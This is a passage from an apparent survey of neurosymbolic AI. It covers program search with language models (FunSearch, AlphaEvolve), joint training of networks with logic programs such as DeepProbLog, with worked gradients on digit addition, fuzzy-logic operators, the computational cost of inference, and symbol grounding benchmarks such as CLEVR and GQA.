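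The same method, in which a language model proposes programs and ordinary software tests them, has produced new mathematics. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in Nature, used this method on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points. FunSearch found a short Python function for ranking the points, and adding them in that order gave a set of 512.

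AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can revise whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally provides. High-scoring programs join the population, and the loop repeats. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires.

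By 2026 researchers had extended this approach to many other problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. There are also open-source versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still have to state what they want, and this can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards until it produced valid solutions. McDermott had the same problem at Digital, where each newly discovered constraint required writing new rules. AlphaEvolve's users instead adjust the rewards and let the search find the program.

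Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found both a benefit and a drawback to writing programs in a readable vocabulary. They were looking for decoders, programs that use noisy measurements to infer which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. When they rewrote a published decoder in their vocabulary of 38 operations, they noticed a setting that the standard software did not expose. Using it cut the error rate from 47.66% to 5.15%. But when they ran AlphaEvolve with the same vocabulary, its best decoder had an error rate of 4.26%, compared with 1.95% when it could write any Python code. The unrestricted decoder was about three times slower, which matters because errors in a quantum computer must be corrected quickly.

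People can read the programs that these systems produce, but they cannot tell from the language model's weights why it proposed a particular change, or whether it worked out an idea or recalled it from its training data. This hardly matters for a cap set, because a short program can check every triple of points. It matters more when the evaluator tests only a sample of cases. A program that schedules jobs in a data centre may do well on last month's jobs and badly on next month's, and somebody then has to read the code to find out why. If the code runs to thousands of lines, reading it may be no easier than auditing XCON's rules.

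## Training a neural network together with a logic program

In the leaf system, a network supplied the probabilities of "toothed", "oval" and "rough" that the rules needed. Training such a network usually requires people to label thousands of photographs feature by feature. Joint training tries to avoid this labelling. A logic program combines the network's probabilities into an answer, and the error in that answer is used to train the network. With the right rules, the network could then learn to recognise toothed leaves from photographs labelled only with species names.

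### Adding two handwritten digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced the task that researchers most often use to test this idea. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting a network supply some of those probabilities. The images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each training example consists of two images and their sum, without the digits themselves. The program has one rule:

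addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.

In English, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. The neural predicate, "digit", is a small network that gives each image a probability for each of the ten digits.

Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, so the label is 3. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, which gives

P(sum = 3) = Σ p1(i) · p2(3 − i), for i from 0 to 3.

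Here p1(i) is the probability that the first image shows i, and p2 is the same for the second image. Early in training, the network might produce these numbers:

| First digit | p1 | p2 of the digit that completes the sum | Product | Share of the total | Slope for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 (for a 3) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 (for a 2) | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 (for a 1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
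| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 (for a 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.3 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.20, so the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Its slope with respect to p1(1) is −p2(2) / P(sum = 3) = −0.5 / 0.20 = −2.5. Its slope with respect to p1(7) is zero, because 7 plus any digit is more than 3. The network computes a score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope with respect to a digit's score is that digit's probability minus its share of the 0.20. This share replaces the target of 0 or 1 used in ordinary training, so the logic program in effect turns the sum into a partial label for each image.

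Gradient descent therefore raises the score for 1 and lowers the scores for 2, 3 and 7. The same calculation for the second image raises the score for 2. The pair 1 + 2 gains because it was already the most probable explanation of the sum. If the network had favoured 2 + 1, this example would have strengthened the wrong digits, and other examples would have had to correct the error. Examples with a sum of 0 or 18 can do this because only two zeros add up to 0 and only two nines add up to 18. Once the network recognises zeros, pairs that add up to 1 serve as labelled examples of a 1.

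DeepProbLog automates this for other programs. It collects the rules and facts relevant to a question, turns them into a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit uses weighted model counting to compute the answer's probability, and also computes the derivative of that probability with respect to each network output. Backpropagation then uses these derivatives to compute gradients for the network's weights.

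Multiplying p1 by p2 treats the two images as independent, which is reasonable for digits drawn at random but not for neighbouring letters in a word. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice. DeepProbLog's rules can make symbols depend on a shared cause, and other neurosymbolic systems represent dependence directly.

### How much the rule helps

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that had to learn the sums directly from the images.

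| Numbers to add | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One digit each | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One digit each | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two digits each | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two digits each | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two digits each | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

DeepProbLog trained on 3,000 examples came close to the accuracy of the plain network trained on 30,000. It only had to learn ten digits, while the plain network had to learn a hundred combinations of them. The results with 300 examples varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A digit network trained on one-digit sums also scored 93.4% on two-digit sums with no further training.

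Joint training also works when many labels are wrong, which causes much trouble for inductive logic programming. When 60% of the sums were replaced with random numbers, the plain network's accuracy fell to 52.7%, while DeepProbLog still scored 92.9%. Adding a rule that some labels are random raised DeepProbLog's accuracy to 94.1%, and the system estimated the share of random labels at 61.8%.

The comparison favours DeepProbLog because only DeepProbLog received the definition of addition. Part of the gap also came from the plain network's design. In the 2018 experiments, Manhaeve and colleagues tried a second plain network that applied the same layers to each image separately. It learned faster and more accurately than the one that took both images together, but still did worse than DeepProbLog. The task is easy without logic when the digits are labelled. Ordinary networks recognise more than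 99% of MNIST digits, which is enough to get about 98% of one-digit sums right. DeepProbLog came close to that accuracy without digit labels.

Training on final answers alone can also fail. In another of the 2019 experiments, each picture showed two coins and was labeled only with whether they showed the same side. The networks did not learn the task in 56 of 100 runs. One reason may be that a network that starts out undecided about both coins gets almost no signal. If a and b are the probabilities of heads, the probability of a match is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and its slope with respect to a is 2b − 1, which is zero when b is 0.5. Adding ten pictures whose labels also gave the side of one coin cut the failures to 7%. Without them, the networks in three-quarters of the successful runs had given the symbols a different meaning from the intended one.

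### Truth as a matter of degree

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A network gives each basic statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and simple formulas replace the logical connectives. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) recommends this set:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- a implies b: 1 − a + ab

Training adjusts the weights to make the rules as true as possible, so a rule can correct the network even on an unlabelled picture. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the example of a picture with two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network gives 0.9 that the first object is a chair, 0.95 that the second is part of it, 0.5 that the second is a cushion and 0.1 that it is an armrest. The "if" side of the rule is then 0.9 ×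 0.95 = 0.855 true and the "then" side 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55 true, which makes the whole rule about 0.62 true. The slope of the rule's truth value is 0.77 for "cushion" and 0.43 for "armrest", so training mainly raises "cushion", as a person would. But the slope for "chair" is −0.43, so training also makes the network less sure that the first object is a chair.

Logic Tensor Networks are about as accurate as DeepProbLog on digit addition when trained on the same number of examples. Their weakness is that a formula can give sensible truth values but slopes that don't help training. If "and" is calculated as the product ab, the slope for a is b. When both statements should be true and the network gives each 0.01, the formula is almost completely false, yet the slope is only 0.01. With ten statements at 0.1 each, the slope for any one of them is 0.1⁹, or one billionth. *sLTN* (2026) lists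 three common faults: slopes that shrink like this, slopes that grow without limit, and formulas that pass a signal to only one input. Using the smaller of a and b as the value of "and" has the third fault, because only the smaller value gets a correction.

Training on a rule that contains "implies" can change the network's outputs in the wrong direction. Suppose the rule is that all ravens are black, and the network gives an object 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black". Training can make the rule truer by raising "black" or by lowering "raven", and the formula above does both. Van Krieken and colleagues calculate that the network could end up at 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black", which satisfies the rule but describes a black object that is probably not a raven. Another standard formula for "implies" divides b by a whenever b is smaller than a. Its slope for "black" is then 1/a, so the pressure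 to raise "black" is strongest when the value for "raven" is low. For an object with 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black", the slope is 10, even though the object is almost certainly not a raven.

The choice of formulas can determine whether the system learns anything. *logLTN* (2023) tested several versions of Logic Tensor Networks on PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and parts. One version identified 1.9% of the objects correctly. Changing one exponent in its formula for "every" raised this to 34.5%, and a version that used logarithms throughout reached 55.5%. Logarithms help because the slope of −ln(ab) with respect to a is −1/a, whatever the value of b. The version with 1.9% accuracy also broke the rules about parts and wholes least often, so obeying the rules is a poor guide to accuracy.

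Repairing the slopes can change what the rules mean. In their experiments, van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvements from combinations of formulas that no longer obey the usual laws of logic, and even the recommended set departs from classical logic. Suppose a rule applies to two of three objects and is 0.7 true of one and 0.8 true of the other. If the rule is written as an implication about all three objects, its average truth is 0.83, because an implication with a false condition counts as fully true. If it covers only the two relevant objects, the average is 0.75. Classical logic treats the two versions as the same rule, so someone who reads the rule classically will slightly misjudge what the system is training towards. Researchers also know little about how the formulas behave in combination, which *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) lists as an open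 question.

### Rules as a penalty, and proofs cut short

Semantic loss goes back to probabilities but uses the rule only as an extra penalty during training. The penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. Suppose a network has separate yes/no outputs for elm and hazel, and gives an unlabelled leaf 0.6 for elm and 0.3 for hazel. If the rule is that exactly one must be true, then P = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the penalty is 0.62. The slope of P is 0.4 with respect to the elm output and −0.2 with respect to the hazel output, so training raises elm and lowers hazel without a label.

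Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced semantic loss in 2018 and tested it on MNIST with 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. Adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised a simple network's accuracy from about 78% to 98%. A ladder network, which uses unlabelled images without any logic, did slightly better, at nearly 99%.

The penalty applies only during training. Marra and colleagues note that the finished network therefore has no explicit reasoning for a person to inspect, and its outputs are not guaranteed to obey the rule. DeepProbLog still uses its program after training, so a person can see which digits led to a sum.

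Scallop also keeps its program, which is written in Datalog, a simpler logic language that comes from databases. It tracks the provenance of each conclusion, meaning the facts that support it, and users can have it keep only the k most probable proofs. In the addition example, k = 1 would keep 1 + 2 and drop the other three pairs. The estimate of P(sum = 3) would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, and the target for the digit 1 would rise from 0.75 to 1. Dropping proofs reduces computation, but training then reinforces the network's best guess sooner, and that guess may be wrong.

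### The logic need not be differentiable

A network can learn from logic that hasn't been rewritten as smooth formulas. Training needs the slope of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, and there are ways to get it without differentiating the reasoning itself. In the addition example, the probability that the check 1 + 2 = 3 succeeds has a slope, even though the check itself does not. LeCun's remark that gradient descent needs every module to be differentiable suggests that the logic must be rewritten first, which Marra and colleagues call a misconception.

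DPNL finds the probability of the correct answer by search. It fixes one symbol at a time and runs a procedure that checks whether the answer is already settled. If the first digit is a 7, the sum cannot be 3, so the search skips all ten possibilities for the second digit. EM-NeSy uses any inference program to calculate how probable each symbol is given the correct answer, then trains the network with those probabilities as labels. In the worked example, these labels are the shares of the total. When the inference is exact, this gives the same gradient as DeepProbLog.

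Abductive learning revises the network's predictions until they fit the rules. Suppose the network predicts the digits 7 and 2, but the correct sum is 3. The program treats one digit as unknown and tries to solve for it. No digit solves 7 + Y = 3, but X + 2 = 3 gives X = 1, so the network trains on 1 and 2 as labels. In 2019 Wang-Zhou Dai and colleagues tested the method on handwritten binary equations labelled only as correct or incorrect. After training on equations of up to eight symbols, their system kept much of its accuracy on equations of up to 26, while the accuracy of recurrent neural networks fell towards chance.

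Two other methods work with a solver whose inner workings are hidden. I-MLE changes the network's scores slightly at random, runs the solver again, and estimates a gradient from the differences between the solutions. Black-box differentiation also makes extra solver calls to build a substitute gradient. Marin Vlastelica and colleagues used it to train a network on pictures of video-game maps. Dijkstra's algorithm chose the routes, and the only labels were the correct routes. The network learned how hard each kind of terrain was to cross, and the combined system found the best route on about 95% of new maps. An ordinary network found it on 23% of the smallest maps and almost none of the larger ones.

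These methods let networks learn from existing solvers, but the gradients from I-MLE and black-box differentiation are approximate. All of the methods must also repeat the symbolic calculation many times during training, and the computation each repetition needs can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

### Speed and ease of use

*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) compares three general-purpose systems, DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS, by implementing the same four small tasks in each. DomiKnowS is a Python system that treats rules as constraints on the network's outputs. The table gives training time per example in milliseconds.

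| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 5.84 | 6.50 | 37.72 |
| Who works where, from artificial data | 20.74 | 1.50 | 14.86 |
| Properties of two lists of numbers | 5.54 | 0.95 | 77.46 |
| Whether a red shape is above a blue circle | 755.13 | 13.17 | 81.02 |

DeepProbLog was the fastest by a small margin on digit addition but 57 times slower than Scallop on the shapes task, which had only 1,000 training pictures and one fixed question. The comparison covers time and memory but not accuracy, so it does not show how much Scallop's shortcuts reduce accuracy.

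All three systems were awkward to use. DeepProbLog requires the user to write code that turns raw data into logical queries, and it could not train on separate labels for two rules at once. Scallop requires knowledge of Datalog. DomiKnowS handles data more conveniently, but the user has to declare every possible query in advance, including ones that never come up. Sinha and colleagues, whose group also develops DomiKnowS, argue that the lack of convenient libraries discourages developers from using neurosymbolic methods. A developer can train an ordinary network with standard tools, so a neurosymbolic system has to improve accuracy or reduce labelling enough to justify the extra work.

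### Somebody has to supply the symbols

Every method here starts with symbols that people chose. In digit addition, people specified that each image shows one of ten digits and wrote the rule that connects the digits to the label. The network only had to learn which digit each image shows.

Learning can fill gaps in the program. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog a sorting program that lacked one decision, whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error. Dai's system had to recognise the symbols and also work out the result of adding each pair of binary digits. But in both cases, people had written the rest of the program and decided where the gap was. Sinha and colleagues observe that most systems still need hand-crafted knowledge, but expect language models to supply more of it.

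Addition suits this method unusually well because its rule fits on one line and has no exceptions. For the leaf system, a botanist would still have to list the features and write the key, and training on more labelled photographs would not add any feature the botanist had left out.

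## The computational cost of logical inference

Slow symbolic inference can make it impractical to train a neural network and a symbolic system together. Inference was slow in symbolic AI long before the two were combined, because the most expressive logics are also the slowest to reason in.

### What a logic can express and how fast it runs

| Logic | A sentence it can express | What reasoning costs |
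|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Ann is a parent of Bob. | The program follows stored links, which is fast |
| Propositional logic | If Ann is at home, Bob is at home. | The search always ends, but *n* statements have 2^*n* combinations of true and false |
| First-order logic | Every person has a mother. | The search may never end if the conclusion does not follow |
| Higher-order logic | Bob has every property that Ann has. | No procedure can find every valid conclusion |

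In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is valid. One way to avoid this problem is grounding, which replaces a rule with all its instances for a fixed list of objects. The rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent mentions three people, so in a town of 1,000 people it has a billion instances.

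Lenat and Marcus want a richer logic that includes higher-order logic and words such as "believes" and "hopes", because people constantly say things like "Ukraine hopes that the US believes that Putin plans to attack". A general theorem prover for such a language combines statements in pairs. In their example, a parent watches a daughter take her first step, and the prover has to work out whether the parent is smiling. It starts with six common-sense rules, such as "people love their children". It adds a description of the scene and the assumption that the parent is not smiling, and reaches a contradiction after about eight steps.

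Eight statements form only 28 pairs to try at the start. Cyc's 30 million assertions form about 4.5 × 10^14 pairs. The assertions in most pairs cannot be combined, but Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step could still produce tens of billions of new conclusions.

### Cyc's special-purpose reasoners

Cyc's developers kept the expressive language but also stored the same knowledge in simpler forms for specialised programs called reasoners. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One works out chains of relations such as "located in" in advance, so checking that Austin is in the Milky Way takes one look-up instead of dozens of steps. Others apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc runs the fastest reasoner that can make progress on a problem, then repeats this until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

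Cyc used its general prover only as a last resort. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, so in about 2013 the company quietly switched it off. This had no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc can produce arguments of a hundred steps in seconds, but it can express questions that none of its reasoners can answer. When a new application ran too slowly, the team showed Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such a long chain, and often wrote another reasoner. Cyc therefore needed hand-written knowledge about how to reason as well as knowledge about the world.

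### Why counting is harder than solving

A neurosymbolic system usually needs a probability as well as a proof. Weighted model counting computes this probability by summing the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy a formula. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard.

Suppose a host has a list of pairs of people who refuse to meet. Finding one guest list that avoids all these pairs is trivial, because the host can invite nobody, but counting all such guest lists is #P-hard. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and a fast one would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If each person attends independently with a known probability, the probability that no such pair attends is a weighted model count.

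In the digit-addition task, two *n*-digit numbers can be read in 10^(2*n*) ways, which is 100 for *n* = 1, 10^8 for *n* = 4 and 10^30 for *n* = 15. Knowing the sum rules out most of these readings, but the number left still grows about tenfold with each added digit. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI* that 6 pairs of one-digit numbers add up to 13, while 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135.

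Carrying removes almost all of this work. In each column,

A + B + C = Y + 10C′

where A and B are the two digits, Y is the digit of the sum, C is the carry coming in and C′ the carry going out. A program can work from right to left and remember just two numbers: the probability that the columns so far match the sum and carry 0, and the probability that they match and carry 1. Each column has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so four-digit numbers need about 800 instead of 10^8.

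*DeepProofLog* (2025) uses tables of this kind. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) reports that for two-digit numbers, carrying reduces the number of separate statements to prove from 199, one for each possible sum, to 22. Researchers now test much longer numbers, up to 256 digits in *Casper* (2026). With numbers this long, even perfect inference cannot make up for misread digits. A network that reads 99% of digits correctly gets every digit of two 100-digit numbers right only 13% of the time.

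Sudoku has no such shortcut. Each of the 81 cells must differ from 20 others, which makes 810 overlapping rules. About 6.67 × 10^21 of the 2 × 10^77 possible ways to fill the grid satisfy all of them.

### Compiling rules into circuits

DeepProbLog and similar systems do the hard part of inference in advance by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Suppose the leaf network gives 0.9 for toothed and 0.7 for rough, and a rule needs the probability of "toothed or rough". Adding the two gives an impossible 1.6, because leaves with both features are counted twice. The compiler rewrites the condition as "toothed, or not toothed and rough". These two cases cannot overlap, so the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. The compiler also makes sure the parts of every "and" have no symbols in common, so multiplying their probabilities is correct.

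Running the finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, and the same circuit can be reused for every new photograph. But separating the cases can copy parts of the formula repeatedly, and in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits of 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers.

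The cost of inference also depends on how the problem is set up. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) found that exact circuits for addition scaled well when the compiler handled the symbols in an order that followed the carries. However, the paper reports no known compiler that can build a circuit of manageable size for the full rules of 9 × 9 Sudoku in reasonable time.

### Searching only where necessary

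*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the circuit by fixing the value of one symbol at a time and searching further only where the answer is not yet determined.

The search can also stop early with guaranteed bounds. In the earlier example of two digits that add up to 3, the exact probability was 0.20. Before the search starts, the bounds are 0 and 1. If the first digit is a 7, which has probability 0.3, the sum cannot be 3, so the upper bound drops to 0.7. If the first digit is a 1, also with probability 0.3, the second must be a 2. This case adds 0.15 to the lower bound and takes another 0.15 off the upper one. After the search has examined two of the ten possible first digits, the bounds are 0.15 and 0.55.

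The table gives the reasoning time per training example and the accuracy on new sums.

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.478 s, 91.0% | 0.030 s, 91.0% | 0.006 s, 91.2% | 0.027 s, 88.5% |
| 3 | timed out | 0.478 s, 87.4% | 0.027 s, 86.4% | 0.017 s, 78.0% |
| 4 | timed out | 6.134 s, 83.2% | 0.265 s, 82.7% | 0.022 s, 59.3% |
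| 8 | timed out | timed out | 1.945 s, 72.3% | 0.014 s, 70.2% |

DPNL was 16 times faster than DeepProbLog at adding two-digit numbers, but each additional digit made its exact search 13 to 16 times slower. The search explores partial readings of the digits separately even when they produce the same carry. Merging those readings would reduce eight-digit addition to 1,600 combinations.

Training can fail when the time limit is too short. When the task was to tell valid 4 × 4 Sudoku grids made of digit images from invalid ones, accuracy was no better than chance with a limit of 0.05 seconds per grid, but 88% with 0.08 seconds. The eight-digit result in the table had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs.

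### Sampling and learned approximations

Sampling replaces the full count with random trials. One sampling method, REINFORCE, draws symbols according to the network's probabilities, applies the rules to them, and makes the draws that gave the right answer more likely. Valentin and colleagues tried it on a real version of the leaf task, with 11 species and three features with 120 possible combinations. It reached 79.6% accuracy in about seven minutes, compared with 80.8% in ten minutes for exact DPNL and 43.3% in an hour for DeepProbLog. Another sampling method, NASR, did no better than chance.

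Random sampling works poorly when success is rare. With two 15-digit numbers and an untrained network that assigns every digit equal probability, at most one draw in 10^15 gives the right sum. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proposes drawing only from assignments that satisfy the rules, and proves that a constant number of such draws gives a good estimate of the gradient. But drawing such assignments is hard, and it is an open question how approximate sampling affects the guarantee.

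The same work proves that estimating the gradient becomes tractable during training. For example, a network that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right answer for each of eight digits puts 92% of the total probability on a single combination of digits. Inference is therefore hardest at the start of training, when the network's predictions are least certain.

A-NeSI trains a second neural network to approximate the counting. The training data is easy to generate. The program creates random digit probabilities, draws digits from them, adds the digits, and trains the second network to predict the sum from the probabilities. The digit network then learns by backpropagation through the second network. After training, the system can discard the second network and add the most probable digits by ordinary arithmetic, so the final step remains readable.

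On 15-digit numbers, A-NeSI got 75.9% of sums right, about what a digit reader with 99% accuracy would achieve, while the exact methods timed out. The second network alone scored only 54.7%. Its errors bias the gradient, which lowers A-NeSI's accuracy on harder tasks. A-NeSI found the best route on 94.6% of 12 × 12 video-game maps but on only 17.1% of 30 × 30 maps.

The method also needs varied made-up probabilities, which *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* calls a significant limitation. Without them, accuracy on 15-digit numbers fell to 0.03%. However, the comparison in the table puts A-NeSI at a disadvantage, because Valentin and colleagues trained it only briefly on numbers of up to four digits. Van Krieken and colleagues had trained it for longer and reached 92.6% accuracy on four-digit numbers.

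A cruder approximation treats every rule as independent. Under that assumption, the 810 Sudoku rules would allow about 7 × 10^35 grids, too many by a factor of about 10^14. Yet *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* found that networks trained this way still recognised close to 99% of the digits in pictures of Sudoku grids. Training needs a gradient that points in roughly the right direction, and a badly wrong probability can still provide one. The approximation did much worse on long additions, where it allowed inconsistent carry values in neighbouring columns.

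### Logic on graphics processors

Hardware adds to the cost. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured how well typical operations use a processor.

| Measure | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Computing throughput | 96.8% | 14.7% |
| Arithmetic units in use | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Data found in the nearest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| Memory bandwidth in use | 39.8% | 70.3% |

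Logical inference accesses memory irregularly, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. A graphics processor also runs threads in groups that execute the same instruction together. When a rule applies to only some threads in a group, the others sit idle. In AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry, the symbolic part accounted for 19.3% of the arithmetic but 63.8% of the running time.

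Better software can remove much of this handicap for circuits. KLay sorts a circuit's nodes into layers that each depend only on the one before, so the chip can compute a whole layer at once. Maene and colleagues tested it on a circuit of 1.1 million nodes for 12 × 12 maps. The time for one training pass over 128 examples fell from 11,485 milliseconds on an ordinary processor to 1.59 on a graphics processor, less than the 2.80 milliseconds the neural network took. KLay still gives the exact answer, but it needs a finished circuit, so it cannot help when the circuit is too large to build.

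REASON is a design for a chip that would sit beside a graphics processor and handle the logic. Wan and colleagues report that it is about 12 times as fast as a desktop graphics processor and 50 times as fast as a small one for robots, but only 1.6 times as fast as the A100, a data-centre processor from 2020. These figures come from simulating a detailed design, not from a manufactured chip. Faster hardware also helps little when search time grows exponentially. If each extra digit makes a search 13 times slower, a chip that is 12 times as fast still can't handle one more digit in the same time.

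### Solvers that handle millions of variables

Satisfiability solvers are strong evidence that a problem can be hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. They look for an assignment of truth values to variables that makes a propositional formula true. This problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet engineers routinely use these solvers to check chip designs and software, with formulas of up to millions of variables.

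Modern solvers add new rules when they reach a contradiction. Suppose a solver guesses that A is true and later that D is true, and the existing rules then force C to be both true and false. The solver traces the contradiction back to A and D, adds the rule "not both A and D", and goes back to change a guess. It never has to explore that combination again, whatever the values of the other variables, and in a large formula this can eliminate an enormous number of assignments. Industrial formulas seem to have structure that makes the added rules useful, though researchers do not fully understand why. The same solvers can fail to solve random formulas with only a few hundred variables.

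A satisfiability solver finds one solution, while weighted model counting must account for all of them. A solver completes a 9 × 9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second, but nobody can compile the circuit for counting the valid grids. Some training methods therefore compute only a single best solution. I-MLE, which learns from repeated calls to a solver, found the best route on 93.7% of the 30 × 30 maps, where exact counting timed out. Its set-up differed from A-NeSI's, so their scores are not directly comparable.

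Marra and colleagues, one of whom also worked on DPNL, call it a misconception that neurosymbolic AI cannot scale. They argue that scaling depends on the representation, the task, its structure and the accuracy required. One of their examples is a neurosymbolic method for protein design, which has trained on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has 20^1000 possible sequences, far too many to sum over. The method instead calculates the probability of each amino acid given all the others, which means considering only 20 options at each of 1,000 positions. A symbolic solver then chooses the final sequence.

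Their reply refutes the general claim, but the successes depend on conditions that do not always hold. Carrying works because the structure of addition is already known, solvers succeed when one solution is enough, and the protein method does not compute the exact probability. Developers have to find the right compromise for each problem, whereas they can often improve a neural network with more data and computation.

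Marra and colleagues also acknowledge that certifying a system's outputs during use may take much more computation than training it. Knowing that a probability lies between 0.15 and 0.55 may be enough for a training step, but not for deciding whether a robot's next move is safe.

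## Choosing the symbols and making them mean what they should

Faster inference does not help if a program's symbols leave out something the task depends on, or if the network attaches them to the wrong things. Neither problem is obvious in digit addition, because everyone already agrees on the ten digits.

### What connects a symbol to the world

A knowledge base could contain thousands of statements about toothed leaves and still have nothing that connects the word "toothed" to the edge of an actual leaf. In *The symbol grounding problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who read them. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

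*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's argument from the philosopher John Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle criticised both symbolic and neural AI, while Harnad criticised only symbolic AI and thought the problem could be solved. Harnad proposed a hybrid in which a neural network ties the names of categories to sensory input. The leaf system with named features has this design, which works only if someone names useful categories and the network learns the intended ones.

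### From 96 kinds of object to photographs

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a test of visual reasoning in which the categories are easy to name. It has 100,000 computer-generated pictures of simple objects and about a million questions about them. Each object has one of three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, which makes 96 kinds of object. Each question comes with a program that answers it. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects and counts them.

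In 2018, Kexin Yi and colleagues built NS-VQA, which used one network to list the objects in a picture and another to turn the question into a program. Ordinary code then ran the program on the list. NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the questions correctly, compared with about 93% for people. But end-to-end networks were close behind. One called MAC scored 98.9% the same year without an explicit list of objects.

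Johnson and colleagues had warned that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well there and still fail in real settings. Even in that world, the meaning of "behind" depends on viewpoint and context, so they had to simplify it to a fixed rule about positions along the camera's line of sight. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) adds that computer-generated pictures often lack the varied lighting, diverse objects and ambiguity of photographs.

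GQA, which Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning released in 2019, contains similar questions about photographs. Its vocabulary has about 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. These allow more than a million pairs of an object and one attribute, but the vocabulary still covers only what somebody chose to name. If it has no entry for "scratched", a program that reasons over it cannot answer a question about scratches.

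People answer about 89% of GQA questions correctly, while MAC scored 54%. Hudson and Manning's Neural State Machine, which turns a photograph into a graph of objects with a probability for each named property, reached 63%. It beat LXMERT, a pretrained network that scored 60%, so explicit structure still helped on photographs. About two years later, in 2021, Microsoft's VinVL, a pretrained network without such structure, overtook it with just under 65%.

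Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, attributes the difference to how symbolic systems and neural networks compress their input. A symbolic system maps it onto a vocabulary fixed in advance, while a network maps it onto patterns learned in training. Learned patterns suit judgements of degree, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, and symbols suit questions with exact answers, such as whether a line of code is well formed. Yang considers it intractable to hand-write a vocabulary that covers as much as a language model does, citing Cyc as the example, and proposes merging existing symbolic systems automatically.

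### Borrowing the symbols from pretrained models

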